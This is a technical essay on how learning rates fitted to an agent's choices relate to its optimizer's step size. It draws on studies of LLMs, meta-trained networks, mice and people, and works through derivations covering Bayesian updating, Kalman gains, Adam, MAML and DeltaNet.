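Schubert and colleagues did this with Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023. In their first task, Claude made 96 visits to four imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. Schubert and colleagues repeated the task 50 times and fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model with separate rates for positive prediction errors (α+) and negative ones (α−). On average, α+ was 0.87 and α− was 0.10. With these rates, a win raises an estimate of 25 cents to about 47 cents, while a loss lowers it to 22.5 cents.

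In another task, each prompt covered a single casino, and the model gained a point for a win and lost a point for a loss. In some blocks, half of the trials described another player's choice of machine and what that player earned. For the model's own choices in these blocks, α+ was 0.35 and α− was 0.08. For the other player's choices, the best-fitting model had only one learning rate, so good and bad outcomes counted about equally.

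The weights were the same throughout, so the training step size cannot explain any of these differences. It is less clear how much of the drop in α+ from 0.87 to 0.35 came from the task, because Schubert and colleagues also changed the payoffs, the wording and the fitted model. The gap between α+ and α− doesn't depend on that comparison, because both rates come from the same fit to the same choices.

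Schubert and colleagues caution that another process might produce the pattern they interpret as unequal learning. One possibility is a tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward. A model without a term for this tendency could only fit the repeated choices by giving losses little weight. The argument about η would still hold, because such a tendency would not be a training step size either.

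They also trained small transformers on these tasks with Adam and then tested them without further weight updates. In the first task, the transformers too learned more from positive prediction errors than from negative ones. Adam has no separate step sizes for good and bad outcomes, so the difference must have come from the procedure the agents had learned.

More recent language models also have different fitted rates in different tasks. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on two bandit tasks, each with two arms. They ran each model 200 times per condition, with 100 trials per run, and used four settings for how randomly the model picks its words. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the typical fitted α was between 0.09 and 0.22, depending on the model and setting. When one arm gave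 a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, it was between 0.17 and 0.33.

These values of α may be quite unreliable because the fitting procedure capped β at 5, and β was almost exactly 5 in nearly every condition. The one large exception was Gemini at the most random setting with unequal arms, where β was about 0.93.

To see why this affects α, suppose rewards count as 1 and 0, and a language model keeps choosing one of two arms that both pay 25% of the time. The value of that arm settles at an average of about 0.25, whatever α is, while the other arm keeps its starting value of 0. With a β of 5, the softmax gives the chosen arm a probability of about 78%. The language models repeated their choices much more often than that. At the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of their losses. A β of 14 would raise the predicted probability to 97%, but that is above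 the limit on β.

With β at its limit, only α can still improve the fit. A low α helps because the chosen arm's value then falls only slightly after a few losses in a row. With a high α, it would fall close to zero, and the fitted model would predict switches that rarely happened. The low estimates of α may therefore reflect how persistently the language models repeated their choices, as well as how slowly they updated. The limit matters less with unequal arms, where a value of 0.75 and a β of 5 already give the better arm about a 98% chance of being chosen. So the limit on β could explain some of the difference in α between the two bandits.

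Wang, Ward and Zhang consider the high β a feature of the language models' choices rather than a distortion caused by the limit. But they also propose richer models, with a term for repeating choices, to test whether the Rescorla–Wagner model is the wrong one here. Until someone fits those models or raises the limit, the values of α are best read as descriptions of behaviour under one restricted model. Still, the training step size cannot explain the different fits because, as with Claude, no weight changed between the two bandits.

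### Separate learning processes in networks and mice

A network's learning within an episode can also change over the course of training while η stays the same. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, trained five recurrent networks for 300 sessions of 500 trials each. The better of two options changed every 60 to 80 trials. They kept η at 0.0005 and updated the weights only between sessions, so any learning within a session had to come from the activations. This learning was weak in early sessions and strong in late ones, when the rewards of the last five trials influenced the networks' next choice much more. That influence depends on both α and β, so it does not show which of them rose.

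Hattori and colleagues also gave mice this task and found that they could disrupt learning across sessions without disrupting learning within a session. They used light to block a form of synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that represents value. Five mice that received this treatment throughout 30 training sessions were slower than five control mice to start basing their choices on recent rewards. The same treatment had no detectable effect on five other mice that had already mastered the task. When the researchers silenced the region's activity in trained mice for single trials, the influence of past rewards on those trials largely disappeared. The mice thus needed this kind of plasticity to acquire the skill efficiently but apparently not to use it, much as the networks needed weight updates only during training. However, the treatment left other forms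 of plasticity intact, and other brain regions also take part in learning from reward, so trained mice may still have relied on some synaptic change within a session. In *Emergence of Rapid Value Inference through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), mice that learned fixed pairings of odours and outcomes formed lasting values that did depend on synaptic plasticity in the basolateral amygdala.

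## What determines the fitted rate, if not the optimizer's step size?

An agent's α depends mostly on the tasks it was trained on. The outer loop adjusts the weights to improve the agent's average performance on those tasks, and some ways of responding to a reward earn more on them than others. If training succeeds, the agent responds in one of the better ways, and α describes that response. The step size η affects how training reaches that response but does not appear in the formulas for the best one.

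### What training aims at

Prediction is the easiest example to follow. In each training episode, a network watches a new coin and gives the probability of heads before every toss. The coins' probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network never sees a coin's true probability, but over many episodes it can learn how often heads follows a given record of tosses. The first toss is heads in half of all episodes. When the first toss is heads, the second is also heads two thirds of the time, because a coin that has just landed heads is more likely to be one that favours heads. After two heads in a row, the next toss is heads three quarters of the time.

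The network's average loss is lowest when it gives exactly these probabilities, so after two heads its prediction should have gone from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4. If heads counts as 1, the first toss produces a prediction error of 1/2 and raises the estimate by 1/6, which is a third of the error. The second produces an error of 1/3 and raises the estimate by 1/12, a quarter of the error. These learning rates of 1/3 and 1/4 come from the mix of coins, so they would be the best rates whichever optimizer trained the network.

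Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. Training on many tasks minimises an average loss of this form:

average loss = Σ P(z) Σ P(h | z) ℓ(h)

Here P(z) is how often task z comes up in training, P(h | z) is the probability of the sequence h in that task, and ℓ(h) is the network's loss on that sequence. If ℓ(h) is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the sequence, the minimum is the Bayesian prediction with P(z) as the prior. When the agent chooses actions, the objective is reward instead, and the optimum is the policy that earns the most across the tasks. The step size is part of the procedure that searches for the minimum and does not appear in the sum, so changing it does not move the minimum.

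The argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal predictions and that training finds them. Ortega and colleagues call the second "a very strong assumption".

### A reward probability that stays the same

The coin example extends to other mixes of tasks. A common way to describe a mix of reward probabilities is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its two numbers act like a record of a earlier rewards and b earlier failures. Beta(1, 1) makes all probabilities equally common, Beta(10, 10) concentrates them around one half, and Beta(0.5, 0.5) makes values near 0 and 1 the most common. After n outcomes, s of them rewards, the Bayesian estimate of an arm's reward probability is:

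V = (a + s)/(a + b + n)

One more outcome r adds r to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. Since a + s equals V(a + b + n), the new estimate is:

(V(a + b + n) + r)/(a + b + n + 1) = V + (r − V)/(a + b + n + 1)

The learning rate is therefore 1/(a + b + n + 1). With Beta(1, 1), it is 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5 and so on, as for the learner that only counts. With Beta(10, 10), it starts at 1/21, because one outcome is weak evidence against the expectation that the arm gives a reward about half the time. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), it starts at 1/2.

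A single fitted α misdescribes such a learner in two ways. First, it averages over a falling rate, so it depends on the length of the episodes, as it does for the learner that only counts. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the rate is 1/3 for an arm's first outcome, 1/22 for the twentieth and 1/102 for the hundredth. The plain average is 0.11 over 20 outcomes and 0.04 over 100.

Second, a constant α makes the estimate depend on the order of outcomes. With α at 0.2 and a starting value of 0.5, two rewards followed by two failures leave the estimate at 0.44, while two failures followed by two rewards leave it at 0.56. The Bayesian estimate is 0.5 in both cases, because an old outcome is as informative as a recent one when the reward probability never changes.

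### A reward that drifts

Old outcomes become less informative if the value of an arm changes. Suppose the value takes a small random step before each trial, with variance D, and the reward equals the value plus noise with variance N. The best estimator for this task is the Kalman filter, one of the models compared on the crab data. If U is the variance of its estimate just before a reward, its learning rate, known as the Kalman gain, is:

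K = U/(U + N)

The reward reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K)U, which equals KN. The next random step then adds D. After enough trials, the reduction and the increase cancel out, so the uncertainty before each reward stays the same:

U = KN + D

The formula for the gain can also be rearranged as U = KN/(1 − K). Setting the two expressions for U equal and dividing by N gives an equation that contains only K and the ratio ρ = D/N:

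K/(1 − K) = K + ρ

This simplifies to K² + ρK − ρ = 0, whose positive solution is:

K = (√(ρ² + 4ρ) − ρ)/2

The gain is about 0.10 when ρ is 0.01, 0.27 when ρ is 0.1, and 0.62 when ρ is 1. For small ρ, it is close to √ρ, so if the typical step is a tenth of the typical noise, the best learning rate is about a tenth. The step variance and the noise variance are both properties of the task.

A constant α suits this task much better than the previous one, but only once the gain has settled. When the initial uncertainty equals N and ρ is 1, the gain is 0.50, 0.60 and 0.615 for the first three rewards and nearly constant after that. When ρ is 0.01, the gain also starts at 0.50, but it has not settled by the tenth reward, when it is 0.12.

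In a bandit, the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The other arm keeps drifting, so the agent's uncertainty about it grows. With ρ at 0.01, the gain for an arm not chosen for 20 trials is 0.23 instead of 0.10. A Rescorla–Wagner model with one α cannot represent this difference in gain. The formula also assumes Gaussian noise in the rewards, so it is only an approximation when rewards are 0 or 1.

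### Do trained networks reach these rates?

Ortega and colleagues trained a 20-unit LSTM to predict coin tosses in sequences of ten, then plotted its memory states along the two directions in which the states varied most. The plot closely resembled the grid produced by counting heads and tails, in which heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads. A learner with a constant α would put those two histories at different points.

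Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran a more thorough test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose ten kinds of prediction task and four kinds of two-armed bandit task for which they could compute the optimal behaviour, and trained ten LSTM agents on each, with episodes of 20 steps. For the prediction tasks, they gave the trained agent and the Bayesian predictor the same observations and measured the difference between their predicted probabilities. They describe the two as "virtually indistinguishable".

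Mikulik and colleagues trained the agents for all the prediction tasks with the same layer sizes, optimizer (Adam) and η (0.0001), so only the tasks differed. They did not report the agents' learning rates, but the optimal rates follow from the formulas above. In the two tasks with bell-shaped noise, the value does not drift, so D is zero and the gain keeps falling.

| What the agent predicted | Mix of tasks | Optimal rates for the first three observations |
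|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Beta(1, 5), mostly low probabilities | 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 |
| Coin tosses | Beta(1, 1) | 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 |
| Coin tosses | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |
| A number with noise of variance 1 | Averages that vary between episodes with variance 1 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |
| A number with noise of variance 0.2 | Averages that vary between episodes with variance 1 | 5/6, 5/11, 5/16 |

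The fitted rate is almost six times as high in the last row as in the first. Agents that match the optimal predictions in both tasks must update at very different rates in the two tasks. The step size η was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference.

The evidence from the bandits is less direct. Several policies can be equally good in a bandit, so Mikulik and colleagues compared only the agents' rewards, which were close to optimal. An agent can earn nearly the optimal reward with a somewhat different learning rate if the difference seldom changes which arm it picks. The optimal agent also sometimes picks an arm because it has little information about that arm, which a softmax over estimated values does not capture. A Rescorla–Wagner fit to its choices could therefore return an α that differs from its true rate of updating.

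Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states by training a separate network to translate the LSTM's state into the statistics a Bayesian agent needs, such as the counts of rewards and failures. The translation was accurate and preserved the outputs. The reverse translation worked less well, probably because the LSTM's state also reflects the order of outcomes, which the counts leave out. Some of the similarity does not come from training. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks could often be translated about as accurately, since even a random recurrent network gives most histories distinct states.

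How closely an agent matches the optimum also depends on its memory. Mikulik and colleagues trained agents that had no recurrent state and saw only a fixed number of recent steps. These agents performed much worse when the window was short. An agent that sees only the last five outcomes cannot average over twenty, so its architecture prevents it from learning as gradually as the task requires.

### Learning rates in people and monkeys

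Animals also adjust their learning rates to the task, although less reliably than the theory predicts. For example, Behrens and colleagues found higher rates in volatile blocks.

*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports an especially large effect of this kind. The mean fitted α was 0.68 in a volatile condition, where the optimal rate was 0.75, and 0.03 in a stable one. The review *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* cites studies that found that monkeys and humans had higher learning rates in volatile environments. It also describes a mouse study in which the best model's learning rate rose and fell with recent surprises. Such a varying rate makes sense when rewards jump instead of drifting, because a surprising outcome may then mean the old estimate is obsolete.

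*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the evidence equivocal and cites studies that found the opposite effect.

The fitted rate also depends on the learner's expectations. In *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior*, people who wrongly believed the environment was stable had lower learning rates when the rewards reversed. A meta-trained agent can make the same kind of mistake, because its expectations come from its training tasks. If those tasks were all stable, it may keep a low learning rate when tested on a volatile task.

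The fitted rate also depends on the learner's physiology. Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, tested 102 people on a bandit with stable phases of 50 to 60 trials and volatile phases in which the probabilities reversed every 10 to 30 trials. Each person did the task once after taking methylphenidate, which raises dopamine and noradrenaline levels, and once after a placebo. The difference in learning rate between volatile and stable phases was larger with the drug, even though the task was the same, so a task's optimal rate only partly explains the fitted rate in people.

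### The course of learning

*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) found that learning within an episode progresses differently from gradient training. If α simply reflected η, it would look like a faster version of gradient training.

In Rabinowitz's first experiment, each problem was to discover a fixed 2 × 2 matrix that turned one pair of numbers into another, with a little noise. Such a matrix has two independent parts, called singular modes, each with its own strength. Rabinowitz trained an ordinary network on a single problem by gradient descent and recorded how long it took to learn each mode. He also trained an LSTM on 80 million episodes, each with a new matrix and 20 examples, then fixed its weights and studied how it learned another new matrix.

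The LSTM needed roughly a thousand times fewer examples than the gradient learner, and its learning time depended much less on a mode's strength. A mode that was 50 times weaker took the gradient learner about 9 times as long to learn, and the LSTM only 1.05 times as long. A higher η would not have removed this difference, because as long as the steps are small, doubling η roughly halves the learning time for strong and weak modes alike.

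Bayesian regression also learns all the modes at about the same time. With so little noise, a few examples are enough to work out the whole matrix, including its weak modes. To check that the difference did not come from the type of network, Rabinowitz trained the same LSTM architecture on a single matrix by gradient descent. This network learned the strong modes first, like the ordinary network.

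Two further experiments gave similar results:

| Task | Comparison | Gradient learner | Meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a 2 × 2 matrix | Time for a mode 50 times weaker | 9 times as long | 1.05 times as long |
| Learn a curve made of five sine waves | Time for the highest frequency relative to the lowest | 6.4 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Learn the best action in each of five contexts | Time for the last context learned relative to the first | About 400 times as long | 4.3 times as long |

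The gradient learner did so badly in the third task because its network shared some weights across contexts. Once it had learned the best action for one context, it also tended to choose that action in the others, so it seldom tried the correct actions for them. With a separate network for each context, the last context took only about twice as long to learn as the first. The LSTM, which had trained on tasks with unrelated contexts, showed little of this interference.

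Rabinowitz also showed that the LSTM's abilities depended on the range of its training tasks. It increasingly failed to learn the full strength of modes stronger than about 95% of those in training. This limit rose when he scaled up the training matrices. In the curve task, he trained another LSTM on curves with only the three highest frequencies, and it never fit the two lower ones, no matter how many examples it was given. A learning rate estimated for the two lower frequencies would be close to zero, even though the network learned the other three quickly.

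### Changing the training histories

The training data can also set the speed of the inner loop when the training objective is not to earn reward. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to imitate other agents as they learned. They ran a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and saved each agent's complete history, from its early, unskilled episodes to its final, skilled ones. The transformer learned to predict the agent's next action from a stretch of this history that covered several episodes. To predict well, it had to anticipate how the agent would improve.

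In one of the tasks, Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid. It knows its own position and gets a reward only at the goal. When Laskin and colleagues gave the trained transformer new goals and kept its weights fixed, it explored, found them, and got better from episode to episode. Another transformer mostly failed to learn new tasks. It was trained only on the episodes of agents that had already mastered their tasks, so its data contained no examples of improvement.

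The main transformer learned new tasks from less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. Laskin and colleagues attribute this partly to how they collected the data. The original algorithm ran many copies of an agent in parallel, and every copy learned from the experience of all the others. The history of a single copy therefore showed faster improvement than that copy's experience alone could have produced.

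They then removed this advantage by using an algorithm with only one copy, and thinned its histories by keeping every tenth episode. The transformer again learned faster than the original algorithm. In a thinned history, the agent improves from one episode to the next by as much as it originally did in ten, so a transformer that imitates this history should improve more per episode.

Thinning the histories changes the amount of improvement between neighbouring episodes in the data, without involving the transformer's η. The transformer then reproduces that improvement. Laskin and colleagues measured it as reward over time and did not fit an α. They also mainly compared the transformer with the original algorithm, which differs from it in more than the spacing of episodes.

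The original algorithm's step size probably matters here, because it affects how quickly the recorded agents improve. But it influences the transformer only through the training data. The step size used to update the transformer's weights is a separate setting. In a bandit version of the experiment, the original algorithm was UCB, which has no weights or gradient step size, and the transformer still learned to explore and pick the better arms.

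### How the step size can still affect α

The arguments so far concern the optimum, and a real network may not reach it. Ortega and colleagues say that whether training finds a near-optimal solution depends partly on the optimizer, the shape of the loss, and the network's memory capacity. Since η is part of the optimizer, it can affect α indirectly.

A simple example shows how. Imagine a network with a single trainable weight w, which directly serves as its learning rate within an episode. It trains on drifting rewards with a ρ of 1, so the best value of w is 0.62. If the loss is ½(w − 0.62)², each update is:

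w ← w − η(w − 0.62)

Starting from 0, the weight takes these values:

| Updates | w with η = 0.001 | w with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

After 100 updates, the agent with the larger η has a much higher fitted rate, but after 10,000 updates the two agents have the same rate. An η above 2 would make w overshoot further with every update, so w would never settle. Real gradients are noisy, so with a constant η, w would keep fluctuating around 0.62, more widely when η is larger.

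The same thing can happen in a real network, where learning within an episode changes as training proceeds. Mikulik and colleagues found that their agents approached the optimal behaviour gradually and mastered some parts of the episode before others. Rabinowitz's LSTM learned weak modes better than strong ones early in training, and only later learned all of them at about the same speed. If two networks train for the same number of updates with different step sizes, they may stop at different stages and therefore have different values of α.

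The step size might also affect which solution training reaches when several are about equally good. In some tasks, a wide range of values of α earns nearly the same reward, so the objective hardly constrains it. Ortega and colleagues note that training runs with different random seeds can produce networks with different internal states for the same task. Changing η could have a similar effect, so α might depend on η even after training has converged.

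Rabinowitz trained the LSTM for the matrix task once with plain stochastic gradient descent and an η of 0.01, and once with Adam and an η of 0.0001. He saw no qualitative difference in how the trained networks learned. This comparison is inconclusive about η's effect on the fitted rate, because the optimizer also changed and the number of training episodes fell from 80 million to 8 million. The two optimizers also scale their steps differently, so the hundredfold difference in η is hard to interpret.

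Isolating the effect of η would require training the same network with the same optimizer and tasks at several step sizes until the loss stops falling, then fitting α to each frozen network. If η affects α only through how far training gets, the fitted rates should agree among networks that reach the same low loss. If they differ, η must also influence which solution training finds. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much α varies when η stays the same.

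## When do the two coincide?

In a network with frozen weights, the optimizer's step size η can affect the fitted rate α only through the weights that training produced. If training continues while someone records the agent's choices, a reward can change the weights before the next choice, and η then affects α directly. In the simplest learner of this kind, the two rates are equal.

### The exact case

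Consider a learner that predicts an arm's reward as a weighted sum of input features:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Its loss is half the squared prediction error, L = ½(r − V)². The slope of this loss with respect to the weight wᵢ is −(r − V)xᵢ, so one step of plain gradient descent gives:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(r − V)xᵢ

*Tutorial* (2018), an introduction to spiking neural networks, derives this rule in nearly the same notation. To see how the prediction changes, multiply each weight's change by its input and add up the results:

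V ← V + η(x₁² + x₂² + …)(r − V)

The sum of squares is the squared length of the input, ‖x‖². This is the Rescorla–Wagner update with:

α = η‖x‖²

The simplest input for a bandit arm is one-hot, with a 1 for that arm and a 0 for every other arm. Its squared length is 1, so α = η. Each weight is then the value of one arm. If the learner chooses by a softmax, fitting the Rescorla–Wagner model to its choices recovers the step size.

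With other inputs, the two rates differ by a known factor. If the features are 1, 2 and 2, the squared length is 9, and an η of 0.01 gives an α of 0.09. Without the ½ in the loss, the slope doubles and α becomes 0.18. Widrow and Hoff's Adaline had seventeen inputs, each +1 or −1, so the squared length was 17. With η at 1/17, α was 1, so one round of adjustments removed the whole error.

Each update multiplies the error on that input by 1 − α, so the error grows if α is above 2. With a squared length of 9, this happens when η is above 0.22. *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (2025) analyses a method that prevents this growth by dividing the step size by 1 + η‖x‖². In a bandit, each update then removes a fraction η‖x‖²/(1 + η‖x‖²) of the error, which is always below 1. With an η of 1 and a squared length of 9, the fraction is 0.9, compared with 9 for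 plain gradient descent.

An engineer can also choose the change in the prediction first and calculate the step size from it. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by dividing the intended change by the squared length of the gradient. In the linear case, an engineer who wants an α of 0.09 would use an η of 0.01 for an input with a squared length of 9, and an η of 0.09 for a one-hot input.

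The match also requires that the arms' inputs don't overlap. Suppose each arm's input includes an extra feature that is always 1, so that A is (1, 0, 1) and B is (0, 1, 1). A reward for choosing A changes A's value by 2η times the prediction error. It also changes B's value by η times that error, because the two arms share a weight. The usual Rescorla–Wagner model doesn't change B's value when A is chosen, so the best-fitting α may be neither η nor 2η.

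### Where the match breaks down

Few engineers train with plain gradient descent, and under Adam the two rates don't match from the first update onward. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first update, after Adam corrects for starting both averages at zero, they equal g and g², where g is the first gradient. The step is therefore η times g/√(g²), which is +η or −η regardless of the size of the error (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).

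With a one-hot input and an η of 0.01, the first update has these effects:

| Prediction error | Change in V, plain gradient descent | As a fraction of the error | Change in V, Adam | As a fraction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars would make the error 100 times as large but leave Adam's first step unchanged, so the fraction of the error corrected by that step would fall to a hundredth of its previous value. Under plain gradient descent, the fraction would stay the same.

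Adam's later steps depend on earlier errors. Suppose the first error on an arm is 0.5 and the second is 0.1. With Adam's usual averaging constants (0.9 and 0.999), the first step is η and the second is 0.80η, although the second error is only a fifth as large. If the agent picks the other arm on the second trial instead, the first arm's value still moves by 0.67η, because Adam's running average still includes the gradient from the first trial. The Rescorla–Wagner model has no such carryover. Fitting it to the agent's choices still gives an α, but that α depends on the size and order of the rewards as well as on η.

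In a deep network, the match fails even under plain gradient descent. For small steps, the prediction changes by approximately:

η‖∇V‖²(r − V)

Here ∇V lists how steeply the prediction rises with each weight. In the linear learner, ∇V is the input x. In a deep network it also depends on the weights, so it changes as they change. For example, a network with two weights in a row and an input of 1 predicts V = w₁w₂. The squared length of ∇V is then w₁² + w₂², which is 0.02 if both weights are 0.1 and 0.98 if both are 0.7. With η fixed at 0.1, α would rise from 0.002 to 0.098 as the weights grew. In a larger network, two arms can also have different values of α at the same moment, because their inputs give different slopes.

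Some agents don't learn values. A basic policy-gradient learner keeps a preference for each arm and chooses by a softmax over them. After a reward r, it raises its preference for the chosen arm by ηr(1 − p), where p is the probability it gave that arm. This update has no prediction error, and nothing makes the preference settle at the average reward. A Rescorla–Wagner fit may still predict the learner's choices fairly well, but there is no reason for α to equal η.

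### Agents observed during training

The two rates can coincide only if the agent's weights are changing while someone records its choices. Even then, they can differ, for example when the optimizer is Adam.

Not every research setting meets this condition. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) lists online learning as a requirement of continual learning but not of the usual protocol of meta-training followed by meta-testing. If a continual learner has no memory except its weights, any lasting effect of a reward on its choices must come from a weight change, and the fitted α describes what the optimizer is doing.

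Streaming agents, which learn from each experience once and then discard it, are the closest modern agents to the exact case. The agents in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) change their weights after every step by η times an increment, which an optimizer may first rescale. The increment is the prediction error multiplied by an eligibility trace, a decaying sum of recent gradients. If the trace contains only the latest gradient and the optimizer does not rescale the increment, such an agent follows the update derived above when it is linear. With a longer trace, a reward also changes the predictions for earlier choices, which does not happen in the Rescorla–Wagner model.

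Streaming agents often use an optimizer that limits η. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) uses Adam as a baseline because it is so common, but notes that other researchers consider it a main source of instability in this setting. One alternative, overshooting-bounded gradient descent, uses this step size:

the smaller of η and 1/(κ · max(|δ|, 1) · ‖z‖₁)

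Here δ is the prediction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace, and κ is a safety factor that the engineer chooses. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) explains that the limit keeps the network's behaviour after an update close to its behaviour before. Because of the limit, the η in the training configuration is only the maximum step size. With a κ of 2 and a ‖z‖₁ of 100, the limit is 0.005 for errors up to 1 and 0.00125 for an error of 4. The step size multiplied by the error is then the same for an error of 4 as for an error of 1. Once the limit applies, errors above 1 no longer produce larger weight changes, and the fraction of the error removed shrinks as the error grows.

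Most deep reinforcement-learning agents update in batches, which also makes α differ from η. Suppose a value learner with one-hot inputs has an η of 0.5 and updates once every ten trials, using the average gradient. If it picks the same arm ten times, that arm's value does not change during the ten trials, then moves halfway to the average of the ten rewards. A Rescorla–Wagner learner with an α of 0.067 would also replace half of its old estimate in ten trials, but gradually. A trial-by-trial fit might therefore return an α near 0.07 when η is 0.5, and the fitted model would shift its choices within the batch, while the learner's values were constant.

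The estimate also depends on details of the code. If the program added the ten gradients instead of averaging them, an η of 0.05 would have the same effect as the 0.5 above. With averaging, an arm that the agent picked only twice in the batch would move a tenth of the way to the average of its two rewards. Many agents also store their experiences and reuse them at random in later updates. A reward may then have no effect for hundreds of trials, or it may change the weights several times.

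A recurrent agent that is still training can learn from a reward through both its activations and its weights. The timing of the weight updates determines which kind of learning a fit measures. Hattori and colleagues' networks changed their weights only between sessions, so a fit within one session would have measured only the learning through activations. In an agent that updates its weights after every trial, both would contribute to the fit. If the activations moved a prediction by 30% of the error and the weight update moved it by another 0.1%, the fitted α would be about 0.301, and almost none of it would come from the optimizer.

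### MAML's inner step size

Some agents have a further rate written into their design, which is neither α nor the η of the outer loop. A well-known example is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It trains a network's starting weights so that one or a few gradient steps on a new task are enough to do well on that task. Beck and colleagues distinguish meta-parameters, which the outer loop trains, from task parameters, which the inner loop produces from the data of one task. In MAML, the meta-parameters are the starting weights θ, and the task parameters are the weights φ after the inner step:

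φ = θ − η_in ∇L_task(θ)

The experimenter usually picks the inner step size, η_in, although the outer loop can also train it. The outer loop changes θ using its own step size, η.

Suppose MAML trains a one-weight predictor on the evenly spread coins from the previous section. The predictor sees one toss, takes one inner step on half the squared error, and predicts the next toss. Its input is one-hot, so α = η_in. If the outer loop trains both the starting weight and η_in, the best starting weight is 1/2 and the best η_in is 1/3. The prediction after heads then rises to 2/3, the correct value. If the experimenter instead fixes η_in at 0.1, the prediction rises only to 0.55. As before, the outer step size η affects only how training reaches the solution.

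In a deep network, η_in has the same complicated relation to α as any other gradient step size. The timing of updates also matters, since some algorithms recompute the task parameters at every step and others less often, as Beck and colleagues note. A MAML agent typically collects several episodes before it takes an inner step, so a fit to its choices within those episodes would show no learning. Freezing all of its weights would stop the inner step as well as the outer one, whereas freezing the recurrent bandit agent's weights stops only its outer learning.

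### Fast weights and plasticity rates

Other networks learn within an episode by changing a second set of connection strengths, called fast weights, while the ordinary slow weights stay fixed. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes an early model, from Hinton and Plaut in 1987, that added fast and slow weights together. It trained both by the same gradient descent but with different learning rates, so both rates were optimizer step sizes.

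In the plastic networks that Miconi and colleagues described in 2018, the outer loop trains the plasticity rate by gradient descent. Each connection combines a fixed weight with a trace, a running average that grows when the two connected units are active together. The plasticity rate sets how quickly the trace follows recent activity. Gradient descent also trains the fixed weights and a coefficient for each connection that sets how much its trace counts. After training, the rate is constant, but the traces keep changing.

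The update of such a trace resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule, because the trace moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a new value on each step. However, the new value is the product of two units' activities, not a reward. A plasticity rate of 0.01 therefore doesn't imply an α of 0.01. How far a reward shifts the next choice also depends on how the network represents rewards and on the coefficients.

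### Layers that compute their own rate

In DeltaNet, a layer for processing sequences, the rate is not a constant at all. The layer stores pairs of vectors, called keys and values, in a matrix S of fast weights. Multiplying S by a key k retrieves the value stored under that key. At each step, the layer produces a key, a new value v and a rate b from its current input, and updates the matrix:

S ← S + b(v − Sk)kᵀ

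The term v − Sk is the difference between the new value and the stored value. Irie and Gershman show that this update is a step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, and call the rate a "dynamic learning rate". The matrix is called "fast weights", but it starts at zero for each sequence, so it is part of the network's activations in the sense used so far.

Retrieving the value under the same key after the update gives:

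Sk + b‖k‖²(v − Sk)

This is the formula from the exact case, with b in place of η and the key in place of the input. Doubling the key's length would quadruple the effect of the update. Irie and Gershman recommend scaling every key to a length of 1, which makes b the fraction of the difference that the layer removes. *Deep Delta Learning* (2026) describes how a b of 1 replaces the stored value completely, while a b of 2 overshoots the new value by as much as the old one fell short.

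The layer computes b by taking a weighted sum of its input and passing it through a squashing function. In *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), this function keeps b between 0 and 1, while the version that Irie and Gershman describe allows values up to 2. The weights in the sum are ordinary weights, which the outer loop trained with step size η. The rate b itself is an activation, and it can differ at every step and in each of the layer's parallel parts, called heads.

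If a DeltaNet layer stored rewards under the arms that produced them, and the network chose by a softmax over the stored values, it would be a Rescorla–Wagner learner with a variable rate. Starting from 0.5, a reward of 1 with a b of 0.2 would raise the stored value to 0.6, and another with a b of 0.7 would raise it to 0.88. But training determines what the keys and values represent, and they may have little to do with arms and rewards. If the network is a language model, one bandit trial may also span dozens of tokens (pieces of text), and the layer updates its matrix at every token, so no single b corresponds to the α of a trial.

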